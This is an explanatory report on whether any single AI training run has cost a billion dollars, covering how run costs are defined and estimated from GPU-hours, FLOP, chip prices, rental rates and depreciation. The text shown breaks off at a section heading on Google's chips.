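# Whether any single AI training run has yet cost a billion dollars

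## What is a training run, and what counts as its cost?

A training run is a continuous computation that sets the parameters of an artificial intelligence model, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest runs produce the general-purpose language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They keep tens of thousands of specialised chips busy for months, and using those chips accounts for most of the expense. Meyer (2024) pointed out in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that companies like OpenAI and Google do not disclose the precise costs. Anyone who wants to know whether a single run has yet cost a billion dollars therefore has to rely on outside estimates, company accounts and passing remarks by executives. They also have to decide which expenses to count, and that choice alone can change the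 figure for one model by a factor of four.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model a very large collection of text and other data and gradually adjusts its parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. A pretrained model can continue a passage of text but makes a poor assistant. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into a usable product. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

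Few developers publish how the computing divides among these stages. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) documents its Olmo 3 models in detail. Pretraining the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 1.05 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour). The developers then made two versions from this base. The version that follows instructions directly took about 7,000 more GPU-hours. The version that reasons at length before answering took about 97,000 more, nearly all for reinforcement learning, in which the model generated huge numbers of attempts averaging more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each.

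That is about 8% of the hours behind the reasoning model, and it leaves out one post-training stage that the two versions shared. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts post-training at 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, about 0.2%. Two developers with different methods are not enough to establish a trend, but heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, also describes improvements in AI capability as coming increasingly from post-training. A cost estimate that stops at the end of pretraining may therefore miss a good deal now, though it missed almost nothing in 2024.

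Olmo 3 also shows why "a training run" is somewhat ambiguous. Pretraining and post-training are separate computing jobs, and a developer can start several rounds of post-training from one pretrained base. The term *final run* avoids this ambiguity by covering all the training, from pretraining to post-training, that directly produced the named model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) defines it similarly, as the compute used to train that specific model.

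### Operations, chip-hours and utilisation

Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Cloud companies charge for time on a chip, not for FLOP, so a run's cost in dollars is calculated from GPU-hours. Many recent estimates are based on Nvidia's H100 chip and use the H100-hour as their unit.

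Converting operations to hours requires a third number, utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. An H100 can in principle carry out about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training, but in practice it does much less because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 30% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million H100-hours. At 15%, the same run takes twice as many hours and costs twice as much.

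*EngGPT2* (2026) puts the whole training pipeline for its model at about 250,000 GPU-hours, or €500,000 at an assumed €2 an hour. Utilisation was 21% in pretraining and well below 10% in post-training, where the chips spend much of their time generating text piece by piece, synchronising with one another and running evaluations. As a result, post-training accounted for 1.6% of the hours but only about 0.6% of the operations. Morrison and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale with Olmo 3, where the chips that update the parameters stood idle about three-quarters of the time during reinforcement learning, waiting for other chips to finish generating attempts. Because an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one, a FLOP count tends to understate how much post-training adds to the bill, and the error grows as developers do more reinforcement learning.

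### Three costs for one model

When people talk about "the cost of a model", they may mean any of three things, each of which contains the one before it.

The narrowest definition counts only the computing for the final run, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3. The company pretrained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, a variant of the H100, in a little under two months. It then extended the length of text the model could handle and carried out post-training. These stages took a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states in its report that this figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, so it is not comparable to another company's yearly research budget.

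A broader measure counts all the computing used to develop the model. Before the final run, a company tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data, and sometimes trains large models it never releases. Some attempts fail partway. This work can easily use more computing than the final run, as the title of Denain and Wu's analysis suggests.

The broadest measure, full development cost, adds the salaries and share awards of the researchers and engineers, and whatever the company paid for text, images or expert-written examples. Published estimates rarely cover all of it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, included the cost of staff and experiments for four models but left out the cost of acquiring data.

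The cost of buying the data centre differs from all three because the chips do other work after the run ends. Their purchase price is typically ten to a hundred times the portion that a single run uses up.

The invented example below shows how much the three measures can differ. It lists a company's spending on one model, excluding data costs for simplicity.

| Spending | Amount | Running total |
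|---|---|---|
| Final run, including post-training | $300 million | $300 million |
| A large attempt, abandoned partway | $100 million | $400 million |
| Experiments | $600 million | $1 billion |
| Staff | $300 million | $1.3 billion |

The model cost $300 million counting only the final run, $1 billion counting all the computing, and $1.3 billion counting full development. A newspaper could fairly call it a billion-dollar model, although no training run in the example cost as much as a third of a billion dollars.

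### The default test

By default, this report counts a run as having cost a billion dollars if the computing for the final run, including post-training, comes to that much at the rental prices large customers paid at the time, without adjusting for inflation. The report also tests runs against the other definitions, since "what the model cost" can reasonably mean the full cost of development.

The question is about a single run, so the cost counted here excludes experiments and abandoned attempts, even if the model could not have been built without them. Including them would give the cost of a research programme. Denain and Wu observe that people who discuss the cost of training a leading model often mean the final run. Post-training is included because the model that the public uses would not exist without it.

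The choice of price is more open to dispute. Rental cost is GPU-hours multiplied by the price of renting the chips. The main alternative, amortised cost, is the share of the chips' purchase price used up during the run, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues found that amortised cost was about half the rental cost on average. Outsiders can find rental prices, and using them measures companies that own their chips in the same way as companies that rent. Executives and companies state costs in dollars of the day, and over the few years that matter here, inflation changes the result far less than the choice between rental and amortised cost does.

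Legislators have defined training cost in nearly the same way. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a "compute cost" above $100 million. It defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run at the average published market prices of cloud computing in the United States when training began. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, also priced training at average cloud market rates. New York has since dropped the dollar figure and kept only the count of operations, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's replacement text, the count also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which supports treating post-training as part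 of the training run.

The one difference between the default test and those laws is that the test uses the prices large customers paid, while the laws used published prices. A company that rents tens of thousands of chips for months does not pay the published price. Cottier and colleagues expected public cloud rates to overstate leading developers' costs because most of these developers own their hardware or have private agreements. Using the lower prices makes a billion dollars harder to reach.

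The price of computing can by itself determine whether a run costs a billion dollars. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's analysis, assumed a going rate of about $2 per H100-hour when it estimated OpenAI's spending in 2024, with a plausible range of $1.50 to $3. At $2, a billion dollars buys 500 million H100-hours, or 100,000 chips running continuously for nearly seven months. The same cluster would reach a billion dollars in about four and a half months at $3 and about nine months at $1.50.

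### Why a billion dollars

The billion-dollar mark comes in large part from predictions by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In August 2023 he suggested that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might follow by 2025, as Meyer reported. In an April 2024 podcast interview, The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024), he said that models already on the market had cost around $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two or three, but that those then in training were "closer in cost to a billion dollars". He expected the cost to reach five or ten billion dollars in 2025 and 2026. He made much the same claim about models "in training today" on another podcast that year, as ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* reported.

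In the April interview, Amodei also recalled that in the late 2010s, when a model cost OpenAI about $10,000 to train, its staff were already asking what $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion might buy. People in the field think in powers of ten, and $1 billion is the next one after $100 million.

Amodei runs a company that trains such models and was in a position to know, but the remarks are imprecise. Amodei named no company or model and did not say whether experiments count. "Closer to" a billion could also cover a wide range, since on a scale of powers of ten, $400 million is already nearer to a billion than to a hundred million. The kind of cost Amodei meant is also unclear. Cottier and colleagues took the April remark to imply an amortised cost, but Amodei had just explained the price of a run as the number of chips times the hours they run, because "you rent them by the hour", which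 describes rental cost.

The other source of the mark is a projection by Cottier and colleagues. They estimated the amortised cost of 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and found that the cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. The most expensive publicly announced run in their data was GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, at $40 million. If the trend continued from there, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

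This projection assumes a constant rate of exponential growth, and the result is sensitive to that rate. Cottier and colleagues gave a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9 for the yearly growth factor. The low end gives around $560 million at the start of 2027, and the high end about $2.3 billion. The projection also uses amortised cost. Rental estimates are about twice as high, and costs growing 2.4 times a year double in roughly nine months, so under the default test the trend reaches a billion dollars in the first half of 2026. Cottier and colleagues acknowledged that cloud prices pointed to an earlier date. If costs have followed the trend, a billion-dollar run would have taken place several months before December 2026.

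## How do outsiders estimate the cost of a run?

The growth trend suggests that a billion-dollar run should already have happened, but showing that a particular run cost that much requires an estimate for that run. Rental cost is GPU-hours times the price per GPU-hour, so outsiders need to find those two numbers.

### Finding the GPU-hours

Some developers disclose the number in a technical report, as DeepSeek did, or on the model card, the short description that accompanies a released model. Readers then don't have to assume how fast the chips worked, and only need to check which stages of training the number covers.

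If a company hasn't disclosed a figure, an outsider can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran. A cluster of 50,000 chips that trains for 100 days uses 50,000 × 100 × 24 = 120 million GPU-hours. If the cluster grows partway through, the outsider calculates the GPU-hours for each period and adds them up. The European Commission (2025) recommends this in its guidelines for companies that must report training compute under the EU's AI Act.

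The remaining option is to start from the total FLOP and work out how long the chips would need:

GPU-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed in FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. Utilisation is the weak point of this estimate because outsiders usually have to guess it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, gives a wider range of 20% to 60%.

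Utilisation matters only when the estimate uses a FLOP figure. Someone who knows how many chips ran and for how many days can estimate the cost directly, since idle chips cost as much as busy ones. Researchers produced many published FLOP figures by multiplying chips, days, peak speed and an assumed utilisation. If they assumed 30% and a reader converts the result back into chip-hours at 50%, the cost estimate will be 40% too low, even if the original chip count was right.

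### Counting operations from the design of the model

For language models there is a simple rule for the total FLOP:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from the two passes that the computer makes over every token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or about four. The estimate counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Counting all of them could make the estimate many times too high.

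Suppose a model has 500 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on 50 trillion tokens. The rule gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. On H100s at 40% utilisation that takes about 105 million GPU-hours, which cost $210 million at $2 an hour.

The rule leaves out the computation for attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the others in the same text. This computation grows with the length of the text, but it is usually a small share of the total. The Joint Research Centre compared the rule with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found a difference of about 6%. The difference would be larger for a model trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

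A count of training tokens leaves a bigger gap for reinforcement learning, because it misses the computing used to generate the model's attempts. Each token in those attempts takes about two operations per active parameter, even if the developer discards the attempt. Epoch AI also records fine-tuning separately from the main compute figure in its database, so anyone who uses that figure may have to add post-training to get the cost of the final run. Figures that companies calculate for regulators can be too high for the final run, because the European Commission tells developers of the largest models to include the computing used to generate private artificial training data, even samples they discard.

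DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of the method because DeepSeek published both the model's design and the GPU-hours used to train it. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing that by the 2.788 million GPU-hours DeepSeek reported gives about a third of the chips' peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training.

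But DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number less precisely and roughly doubles the chips' peak speed. The chips ran at only about a sixth of the 8-bit peak. An outsider who knew the design and assumed 40% of that peak would have predicted about 1.15 million GPU-hours, less than half the true number.

Most checks give better results than that. The Joint Research Centre found that estimates from hardware and estimates from the model's design differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average where developers had disclosed enough to use both methods. Those developers were unusually open, though, so the agreement is less reassuring for a model whose parameter count is only rumoured.

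If a model's design is secret and little is known about the hardware, researchers can still infer its training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI collects models with known training compute, fits a curve of score against compute for each of many tests, and uses the curves to estimate the compute that would explain the scores of the model in question. This can mislead because developers keep learning to get higher scores from the same compute. Epoch AI tries to limit the error by comparing models of similar efficiency, but a developer that had found a much better method would still appear to have used more compute than it did.

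### Putting a price on the hours

There is no single price for an H100-hour. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, tracks the price of one-year rental contracts through a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies, which the firm checks against actual transactions. Its price for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis says the prices on cloud companies' websites often change only after contract prices have.

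The length of the contract can affect the price even more than the date. *Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), compared what customers pay for each megawatt of computing capacity. Contracts of three to six months cost about $40 million per megawatt per year, recent three-year contracts over $20 million, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. AI laboratories mostly sign for four or five years and take very large clusters.

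So an estimate of a 2026 run at short-term prices could be two to four times too high for a laboratory with a long contract. The default test uses what large customers paid, which for most leading laboratories is a long-contract price, possibly agreed years before the run. Estimators seldom have that price. Cottier and colleagues used the rental price from around the date when the developer published the model. That is a reasonable substitute when prices are stable, but a poor one when they can rise by 38% in five months. Prices can also fall, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of capacity. Companies that own their chips pay no rent, and the next section discusses what cost to assign them.

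### What a billion dollars buys

At $2 an hour, a billion dollars buys 500 million H100-hours. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that is enough for about 7 × 10^26 operations, seven times the threshold in New York's law. The same money would buy 8.4 × 10^26 operations at the October 2025 price of $1.70 an hour, and 6.1 × 10^26 at the March 2026 price of $2.35.

Newer chips change the result again. The GB300 is the Nvidia chip that cloud companies were installing in large clusters during 2026, and its hourly price has to be calculated from the megawatt figures. According to SemiAnalysis, 100 megawatts supports about 48,000 of these chips, so one megawatt supplies about 4.2 million chip-hours a year. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the cloud company Nscale's long contracts bring in an average of $13.45 million per megawatt per year, which is about $3.20 per chip-hour. The five-year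 contracts range from $2.30 to $4.45 per chip-hour.

At $3.20 an hour, the GB300 costs 1.6 times as much as an H100 at $2, so it is cheaper per operation if it is more than 1.6 times as fast. Nvidia specifies about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second for the GB300, or 2.5 times the H100's speed. The table is based on the assumptions that utilisation is 40% throughout and that the 8-bit speed is twice the 16-bit speed.

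| Chip and arithmetic | Price per chip-hour | FLOP for $1 billion | Cost of 7 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | $2.00 | 7 × 10^26 | $1 billion |
| H100, 8-bit | $2.00 | 1.4 × 10^27 | $500 million |
| GB300, 16-bit | $3.20 | 1.1 × 10^27 | $630 million |
| GB300, 8-bit | $3.20 | 2.3 × 10^27 | $320 million |

The 8-bit rows are a best case, because DeepSeek fell far short of 40% of the 8-bit peak and developers generally keep some calculations in a more precise format. Still, a run that would have cost a billion dollars on H100s could cost well under two-thirds of that on GB300s with a long contract and some 8-bit arithmetic. A FLOP count is therefore a poor guide to cost unless one knows which chips were used and when.

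Epoch AI found that computing performance per dollar of hardware has improved over the long run by a factor of about 1.35 a year, which would halve the cost of a fixed number of operations in a little over two years. Rental prices do not follow that trend closely. On a short contract at $40 million per megawatt, a GB300 costs about $9.50 an hour. At that price, the 16-bit run in the table would cost $1.9 billion, nearly twice as much as on the older chip at $2 an hour.

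### Evidence for chip counts and durations

Estimators often know more about the most secretive developers' data centres than about their models. Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from the cluster, the length of the run and the price of computing because it had less information about the FLOP used in training.

Satellite images can show the size of a data centre, the cooling equipment around it and roughly when construction finished. An analyst can use these to estimate how many chips the site could hold, but the images cannot show which chips are inside or what they are being used for. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI combined its analysis of images of a Microsoft site in Arizona with a third party's estimate, and its highest figure for the number of chips was still two and a half times its lowest.

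Outsiders can also estimate the number of chips from the power supply. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. In its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplied this by 2.03 to account for other computing equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. That makes 1.7 kilowatts per chip, so 100 megawatts would supply about 59,000 H100s. The documentation for Epoch AI's database uses lower multipliers for 2025, 1.82 and 1.08, which would raise the number to about 73,000.

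A difference of a quarter is small compared with the other uncertainties. Mistaking a site's power capacity for its power use is a more serious risk, because a site can have its power connection months before it has all its chips. Actual consumption is better evidence, but chips in training draw on average only about three-quarters of their peak power, so dividing consumption by peak power underestimates the number of chips.

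Even with an exact count of the chips at a site, outsiders would still have to estimate how many of them trained the model, because some may have been serving customers or running experiments. The company may also have spread the run across several sites, in which case a count at one site would be too low.

Outsiders usually estimate how long a run lasted from staff remarks, press reports, the date when a cluster opened and the date when the model came out. The release date gives only the latest possible end of training, since developers test models before releasing them. The Joint Research Centre puts most leading runs at two to four months. Epoch AI calculated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods, though its range for that limit is about six to fourteen months.

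Multiplying a chip count by these durations and an hourly price gives a rough range of costs. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 H100s would cost $290 million to $590 million for two to four months, and about $1.3 billion for nine. To spend a billion dollars in four months, a developer would need about 170,000 H100s, which would draw about 290 megawatts at peak on the assumptions Epoch AI used for Grok 4. A cluster of that size is hard to hide, so the lack of any sign of one is fairly good evidence against a billion-dollar run at that price.

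Remarks by executives and engineers can be the best evidence available, because the speakers know the answer. But the speakers also have reasons to make a model sound impressive, and they seldom define their terms. If one says a new model used ten times the compute of the last one, any error in the estimate for the old model carries over to the new one. It may also be unclear whether the speaker means pretraining or the whole run. Epoch AI, which described xAI's public statements as "often vague", based its estimate for Grok 4 on what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. An exact number of chips and days from an engineer deserves much more weight than a multiple announced at a product launch.

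### How the errors multiply

For a large commercial run, outsiders often know the type of chip, and the manufacturer publishes its peak speed. They can usually estimate a price range. They partly guess the number of chips and the length of the run. Utilisation, active parameters and training tokens tend to be complete guesses unless the developer has published them.

The estimator multiplies these inputs, so their errors multiply too. In Epoch AI's calculation for GPT-4.5, the high value was 2.5 times the low value for the number of chips, 1.8 times for the duration and twice for the price. The cost is therefore about nine times as large with all the high values as with all the low ones. All three inputs are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, there is an 80% chance that the true cost lies in a range whose top is about 3.7 times its bottom. But they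 may not be independent, since a single leak or press report can supply both the chip count and the dates.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) warned that true costs could be several times larger or smaller than its figures, because those figures relied on other estimates. The group's database now gives each entry one of three confidence labels. "Confident" means a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the recorded one. For "likely" the factor is 10, and for "speculative" it is 31. Epoch AI cites GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry, because its compute figure relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and duration. By comparison, the European Commission expects developers, who have their own records, to get within 30% of the true value.

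The labels cover uncertainty about compute but not about price. Even the narrowest of these margins would give a $400 million estimate a range of about $130 million to $1.2 billion.

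## How does the answer change when a company owns its chips?

Companies that train on their own chips, as Google and Meta do, don't pay rent for them. They bought the equipment earlier and will go on using it after the run ends. The cost of the run can therefore be counted either as the share of the equipment's cost assigned to that run (its amortised cost) or as the price of renting the same hours. Cottier and colleagues found that the rental figure was about twice the amortised one on average.

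### How to amortise a run

Cottier and colleagues begin with the cost of buying a chip and the other hardware it needs for training. They multiply the chip's price by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the network that connects the servers. A $20,000 chip therefore costs about $40,000 installed.

That equipment loses value even if it never breaks, because newer chips do more work per dollar. Cottier and colleagues assume that the loss keeps pace with the long-run improvement in chips, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip is then worth about 72% of its purchase cost after one year and 52% after two:

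Value at start of run = purchase cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

The amortised cost is the value that disappears while the run is going on:

Amortised cost ≈ value per chip at start × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Dividing GPU-hours by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts them to chip-years. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chip is losing value when the run starts, calculated as 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. The formula assumes the loss is linear, which makes the result a few per cent too high for a run of three or four months.

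Cottier and colleagues add the cost of electricity. They multiply the GPU-hours by the server's maximum power per chip, the average share of that power it uses, an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and the price of electricity. Across the models they studied, energy averaged 9% of the total cost and the chips themselves 44%.

In their accounts, companies use a simpler method called straight-line depreciation, which spreads the purchase price evenly over the years they expect to use the equipment, known as its useful life. With a six-year life, the expense is about 17% of the price each year. Under the formula above, the loss is 28% of the price in the first year and about 5% in the sixth, so a run on new chips costs a good deal more under the formula than in the company's books.

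### One run under each convention

Suppose a company buys 100,000 chips for $40,000 each, all equipment included, and trains a model on them for 100 days. The equipment costs $4 billion and the run uses 240 million GPU-hours. The price is realistic because *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips at about $3 million, or $42,000 per chip.

Epoch AI assumed that an H100, including its share of the server and cooling, needs 1.7 kilowatts at peak. If each chip in the run averages three-quarters of that, the run uses about 306 million kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $25 million.

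| Convention | Before electricity | With electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, six years | $183 million | $208 million |
| Straight line, four years | $274 million | $299 million |
| Straight line, three years | $365 million | $390 million |
| Cottier and colleagues' formula, new chips | $353 million | $378 million |
| Cottier and colleagues' formula, chips one year old | $256 million | $281 million |
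| Rental at $2 an hour | – | $480 million |
| Rental at $3 an hour | – | $720 million |
| Rental at $4 an hour | – | $960 million |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, for the same chips doing the same work. None reaches a billion dollars, but at $4 an hour the run would reach it with only four more days. At $2 an hour, the run would have to last about seven months in total. With six-year depreciation, it would have to last about sixteen months, far longer than the roughly nine months that Epoch AI considered economically sensible. Under that accounting method, a single run on a cluster of this size would therefore almost never cost a billion dollars.

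The formula's result depends on how fast chips lose value. Cottier and colleagues cite a 90% range of 0.10 to 0.18 orders of magnitude per year, which gives $252 million to $454 million for new chips. Their estimates for real models changed less, by −15% to +10% on average. Many of those models ran on older chips, and when chips lose value faster, an older chip has less value left to lose.

### Why renting costs more

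Inflated list prices alone don't explain the gap between rental and amortised cost. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes, concluded that prices for a three-year commitment were closest to what developers would really pay, and used those by default.

Part of the gap comes from owners' expenses that the amortised figure leaves out. The largest is probably financing. Cape Fear Advisors reports that IREN, a company that builds data centres and rents out chips, borrowed at about 7% for its contract with Microsoft. At that rate, financing $4 billion of equipment for 100 days costs $77 million. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that maintenance costs 3% of the purchase price a year, which adds $33 million. IREN's data centre cost about half as much as the servers inside it. A building in that proportion adds a little under $30 million if its cost is spread over an assumed 20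 years.

Adding these items and electricity raises the six-year figure from $183 million to about $345 million. Renting at $2 an hour costs $480 million, and the difference has to cover the rental company's staff, the hours when nobody rents the chips, and profit.

If the chips last three years, the same additions bring the owner's cost to nearly $530 million, more than the rent. So a company that rents out a $40,000 chip for $2 an hour must expect to keep it rented at around that price for more than three years. Every rental price depends on a guess about how long the chip will stay useful, so using rental prices doesn't avoid the dispute about chip lifetimes.

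Cottier and colleagues could compare their estimates with independent cost information for only two models. For BLOOM, an openly developed language model, the project's grant and energy records imply that the final training run cost about $1.2 million. Their amortised estimate was $0.8 million and their rental estimate was $2 million. For Meta's OPT-175B, the training log gives a rate of $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million in total, compared with an amortised estimate of $0.7 million and a rental estimate of $1.5 million. The amortised estimate was too low for both models, while the rental estimate was too high for BLOOM and too low for OPT-175B. Two small models aren't enough to show which method is better, but these results give no reason to think that rental prices always overstate the cost.

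### How long AI chips last

Large technology companies mostly depreciate their servers over five or six years. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares their latest annual reports. Alphabet and the cloud company CoreWeave generally use six years. Amazon uses six for most servers and five for some, Meta uses five to 5.5, and Microsoft gives a range of two to six. On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some equipment because of the pace of AI development, adding $1.4 billion to that year's depreciation. On the same day, Meta lengthened its estimate for most of its servers, reducing its depreciation by $2.92 billion.

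The argument became public in late 2025, when the investor Michael Burry accused the big technology companies of understating depreciation. He put the shortfall at $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 (Cooper, *Hyperscaler depreciation*, 2026). Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate their chips over four to six years because the chips stay in use that long, according to the National Law Review. Other critics went further than Burry. Kshirsagar argued in *Lifespan of AI Chips* for a life of one to three years, and a critic quoted by Fortune (2025) said one or two. With a one-year life, the shortest of these estimates, the 100-day run would cost $1.1 billion before electricity.

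Kshirsagar gives two reasons why chips might have a short life, physical wear and competition from newer chips. The evidence for wear is thin and comes largely from an unnamed Google architect, who said heavily used chips survive one or two years, three at most. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records of real fleets. Google Cloud kept Nvidia's P100 in service until nine years after its launch, and Microsoft kept the V100 for eight. An American supercomputing centre replaced six of 1,056 newer chips, with annual replacement rates of 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100, though it had tracked the H100s for less than five months.

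Competition from newer chips is the better argument, but rental prices suggest it didn't make the H100 nearly worthless within three years. Kshirsagar notes that Nvidia's GB200 runs finished models four to five times as fast as the H100, and a data centre with limited power has good reason to replace its older chips. Yet SemiAnalysis recorded a 38% rise in the H100's rent in the five months to March 2026, when the chip was already more than three years old. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported even higher prices for completed rentals in October. Cape Fear Advisors also reports that CoreWeave renewed a contract for A100s, released in 2020, for three more years.

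The critic in Fortune discounted this kind of evidence, arguing that demand for old chips is high because investors are subsidising the price of AI services, and that it could disappear if their money runs out. The unsold servers and falling rents that The Information described in November 2026 could be an early sign of that, or a temporary surplus. On the evidence so far, a useful life of four to six years is more plausible than one to three.

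The cost of one run also depends on when in a chip's life the run takes place, not only on how long the chip lasts. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that old chips can still work even if the accounting is wrong, because what a company paid for a chip, what the chip earns, what a buyer would pay for it and what equivalent computing would cost new are four different values. A chip may run for eight years and still lose a quarter of its market value in the first. If the developer trained on it during that year, spreading its price evenly over six years understates the value the run used up.

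### Resale value

A company that replaces its chips early can sell them, so critics and defenders of long depreciation lives disagree more than they need to. Cooper notes that depreciation covers the purchase price minus what the company expects to get back. If the company in the example sells its equipment after three years for 38% of what it paid, the value the formula predicts, the cost of the run before electricity falls from $365 million to about $226 million. That is much closer to the six-year figure of $183 million.

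Second-hand prices provide a check on that assumption. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of building AI systems from discarded chips, collected prices from eBay. By March 2026, almost six years after its release, the A100 sold for $1,900. It had lost 84% of its price, close to the 85% the formula predicts. The older V100 sold for $60 and had lost 99%, more than the predicted 92%.

But these prices are for single cards, and the chips are only about half the cost of a training cluster. A company would also find it harder to sell 100,000 cards than one. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that a used H100 is useful only to someone who already has the power, cooling and expertise to run it. Those buyers are mostly the companies that would be selling, so prices could fall sharply if several of them replaced their chips at once.

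### Idle chips

Owners also have to decide how to account for the hours when their chips sit idle between runs. *Beyond Benchmarks* divides the hourly depreciation by the share of time the chips are in use. If the chips are in use 70% of the time, the six-year figure rises from $183 million to $261 million, and the three-year figure from $365 million to $521 million. Cottier and colleagues charge a run only for the hours it used.

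Including idle time makes sense if the company kept the chips free to prepare for this run, but less sense if it bought too many. Economists would count the opportunity cost, which is what the chips could have earned in another use. That is the market rent if the developer could have rented out its whole cluster, but almost nothing if no one wanted its spare chips, in which case one more run costs little beyond the $25 million for electricity. Both situations may exist at once. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say that some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out surplus servers.

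### Long contracts and list prices

The factor of two between rental and amortised cost is an average, and the actual ratio depends heavily on the contract. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* reports that, at the on-demand prices cloud companies quoted in October 2025, renting one of the 72-chip racks for a year cost well over its purchase price and yearly running costs combined. That implies a rate of more than $4.75 per chip-hour, at which the 100-day run would cost over $1.1 billion.

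Microsoft's five-year contract with IREN is at the other end. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Microsoft pays $9.7 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment, and that the servers cost IREN $29 million per megawatt. A year's rent is about a third of the price of the servers. At the same ratio, the run in the example would cost about $367 million, slightly less than the formula gives for an owner with new chips. A customer that commits for five years pays for most of the equipment, so renting should cost about as much as owning.

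AI developers do not always sign for that long. SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic and Google under contracts that either side can end on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Cape Fear Advisors calculates the prices at about $5.27 and $11.46 per GPU-hour. At the lower price, the run would cost $1.26 billion. The chips may differ from those in the example, and a developer may want such capacity more for serving customers than for training. But large customers have agreed to pay these prices, and they count under the default test if a developer used that capacity for a run.

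Advertised prices are less useful than the prices of completed rentals. EconoTimes found a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for the H100 in mid-October 2026, against $2.74 for completed rentals. The two figures come from different samples, but over 240 million GPU-hours the difference is about $190 million.

### What Google's chips cost Google

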